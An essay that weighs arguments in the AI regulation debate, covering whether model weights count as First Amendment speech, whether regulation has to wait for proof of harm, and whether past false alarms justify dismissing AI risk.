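Defense Distributed publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued and argued that the US First Amendment protects all computer code.

The argument that AI models can't be regulated because code is speech would also protect ransomware, which is code too. Even if all code is speech, governments can still punish some speech, such as fraud and threats. The slogan "you can't ban mathematics" also proves too much, because a file of stolen medical records is only numbers, just as a model's weights are.

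The law professor Orin Kerr used a similar comparison against the Junger ruling, in which judges had reasoned that source code lets programmers exchange ideas about programming. Kerr replied that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes this reply and adds an argument about AI:

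1. The Bernstein ruling protected source code because cryptographers read and write it to share ideas.
2. Weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand just by reading them.
3. People mainly use weights to make a computer run the model.
4. So sharing weights is not generally speech.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A restriction that stopped people from using AI models might violate their rights, as a ban on selling a video game would. If someone published weights as a protest against regulation, the government could restrict publication only for an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech, and only as far as necessary.

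The lawyer Michel Paradis disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights represent the human writing that its developers chose to train it on, and the Supreme Court has held that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would behave differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In his view, it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because they can't read the marks on a music CD either.

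Paradis concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws about the size, development or distribution of language models. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. He says some laws would pass, especially in national security. He also thinks governments could ban AI systems from giving instructions for making illegal drugs.

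The CD is a good counterexample to the claim that speech must be readable. Rozenshtein's point about purpose is stronger, because a CD plays the song a musician recorded, while a model produces text nobody has written yet. Paradis accepts that models transform their source material far more than a recording does, but he finds no basis in existing law for treating this as decisive.

His argument may also cover too much. He defines a large language model as any AI model trained on a body of speech, which seems to include a spam filter trained on a carefully chosen set of emails. It would be strange to require a compelling interest for every rule about spam filter design.

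The most recent appeals ruling on code is closer to Rozenshtein's view, although it concerned gun files. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Laws against distributing viruses and ransomware are therefore not automatically unconstitutional. Under the ruling, courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't given enough detail about its files. By these standards, a researcher who shares model weights for colleagues to study probably has a better claim than a company that releases them for people to run.

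Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to settle whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that appeals courts disagree. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the court hasn't yet decided whether to take the case.

The government might lose a case about weights even if they aren't speech. Stout notes that American export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and that the main emergency sanctions law exempts "informational materials". But a company that objects to a disclosure rule can't rely on the claim that disclosure is speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a court found California's law on disclosing training data likely constitutional, because it gives customers information about what they are buying. Sokhansanj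 and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that such laws may still conflict with the First Amendment.

The best version of the "code is speech" argument is that a government needs a much stronger reason to suppress ideas than to control what a program does when someone runs it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a law that came to reflect this distinction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator's first draft would have criminalized publishing any bomb-making information on the internet, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

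### "There is no proof of harm yet"

In 1937 an American company sold a new liquid medicine without testing whether it was safe. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. There had been no proof of harm when the medicine went on sale, because nobody had taken it. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

A rule against acting before harm is proven would forbid that requirement. In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated*, the firm's speakers argue that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development until they better understand its marginal risks. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, would rely on companies' own caution and on lawsuits over "harms that do materialize".

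Lyons replies that AI models differ from drugs because a drug has a fixed chemical structure and measurable risks, while a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests in ways its developers can't predict. This is a good reason to doubt that a test could prove a model safe, but a poor reason not to test for particular dangers, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network. An article in Just Security reports that the order the administration eventually signed rejects mandatory review but provides for a government benchmark of dangerous hacking ability.

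Lyons also praises Anthropic for testing Mythos and withholding it from the public. Anthropic did this before Mythos had caused any proven harm, so he evidently accepts acting early. He objects to the government requiring it, partly because start-ups can't afford compliance as easily as large companies can. That concern is reasonable, but it isn't an argument for waiting until harm is proven.

Other opponents accept the comparison with drugs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* says requiring official approval has held back promising medicines too. This position is consistent, and economists do disagree about how strict drug approval should be. But the same argument would also apply to airliners, and few people would fly on a new type that nobody had tested.

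Lack of proof is a fair reason for delay if researchers have looked hard for the harm and not found it. Suppose people initially think there is a 30% chance that criminals are using a model in a certain way. If investigators would notice such misuse 90% of the time but have found none, the chance falls to about 4%. If they would notice it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people actually use AI, so the second case may often be more realistic. They favor funding more research and requiring companies to report incidents. Waiting also makes more sense when early harm would be small and reversible.

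### "Past alarms were false"

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. He calls the fear of AI the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies, such as cheap novels, films, comic books and video games. He expects this fear to look overblown in time.

If earlier false alarms were enough to dismiss a new one, nobody should have believed the warnings about cigarettes or asbestos. Barthold's list includes only alarms that he considers false. They are also all worries about media corrupting their audience, so the list may help assess the fear that chatbots will make teenagers lazy, but it is much less relevant to whether a model can hack into a bank.

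In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Ng uses a different precedent. He argues that exaggerated fears held back nuclear power, so people burned more fossil fuels, and the resulting air pollution caused millions of premature deaths. If he is right, false alarms can be extremely harmful. But someone still has to work out whether a particular warning about AI is false, and some alarms look false only because people acted on them. Warnings about the year 2000 bug, for example, can look false because programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle the new date.

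A poor record of warnings can justify delay if the earlier warnings used the same reasoning or came from the same people, and if the record includes the warnings that were right. Whether delay is justified also depends on what the precautions cost. Suppose only one warning in twenty is true, and a precaution against the true one would prevent $1 billion of damage. If each precaution costs $10 million, acting on all twenty warnings costs $200 million and is worthwhile. If each costs $100 million, acting on all twenty costs $2 billion, and it would be better to ignore them all unless someone can tell which one is true.

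### Comparing the faults on the two sides

The weakest arguments on both sides rely on one fact to settle the question. Advocates of restriction tend to point to a possible harm and leave out how likely it is, how much AI adds to it and what benefits people would lose under a restriction. Opponents tend to point to a flaw in a rule and treat the rule as useless. To repair these arguments, both sides have to estimate how much difference a rule would make.

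Comparing the two sides by counting their worst statements would be unfair. Bedor's blog post is cruder than the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, but a blog post isn't comparable to a long policy paper. Narayanan and Kapoor are as careful as most advocates of restriction. Some officials were no more careful than Bedor when they demanded in June that nobody be able to bypass a model's safeguards.

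It is better to compare the repaired arguments, and which side has the better case depends on the proposed regulation. Opponents have the better case on banning all open-weight models, since many criminals would find substitutes and honest users would lose a great deal.

Their arguments are much weaker against testing the most capable models before release. The companies that build these models can't easily ignore the law, and a country could require a short test without losing its lead. A test for hacking ability doesn't suppress anyone's ideas, and it is a way to find out whether a model is dangerous. Lyons's worry about start-ups still applies, and it's unclear whether the tests measure the right things.
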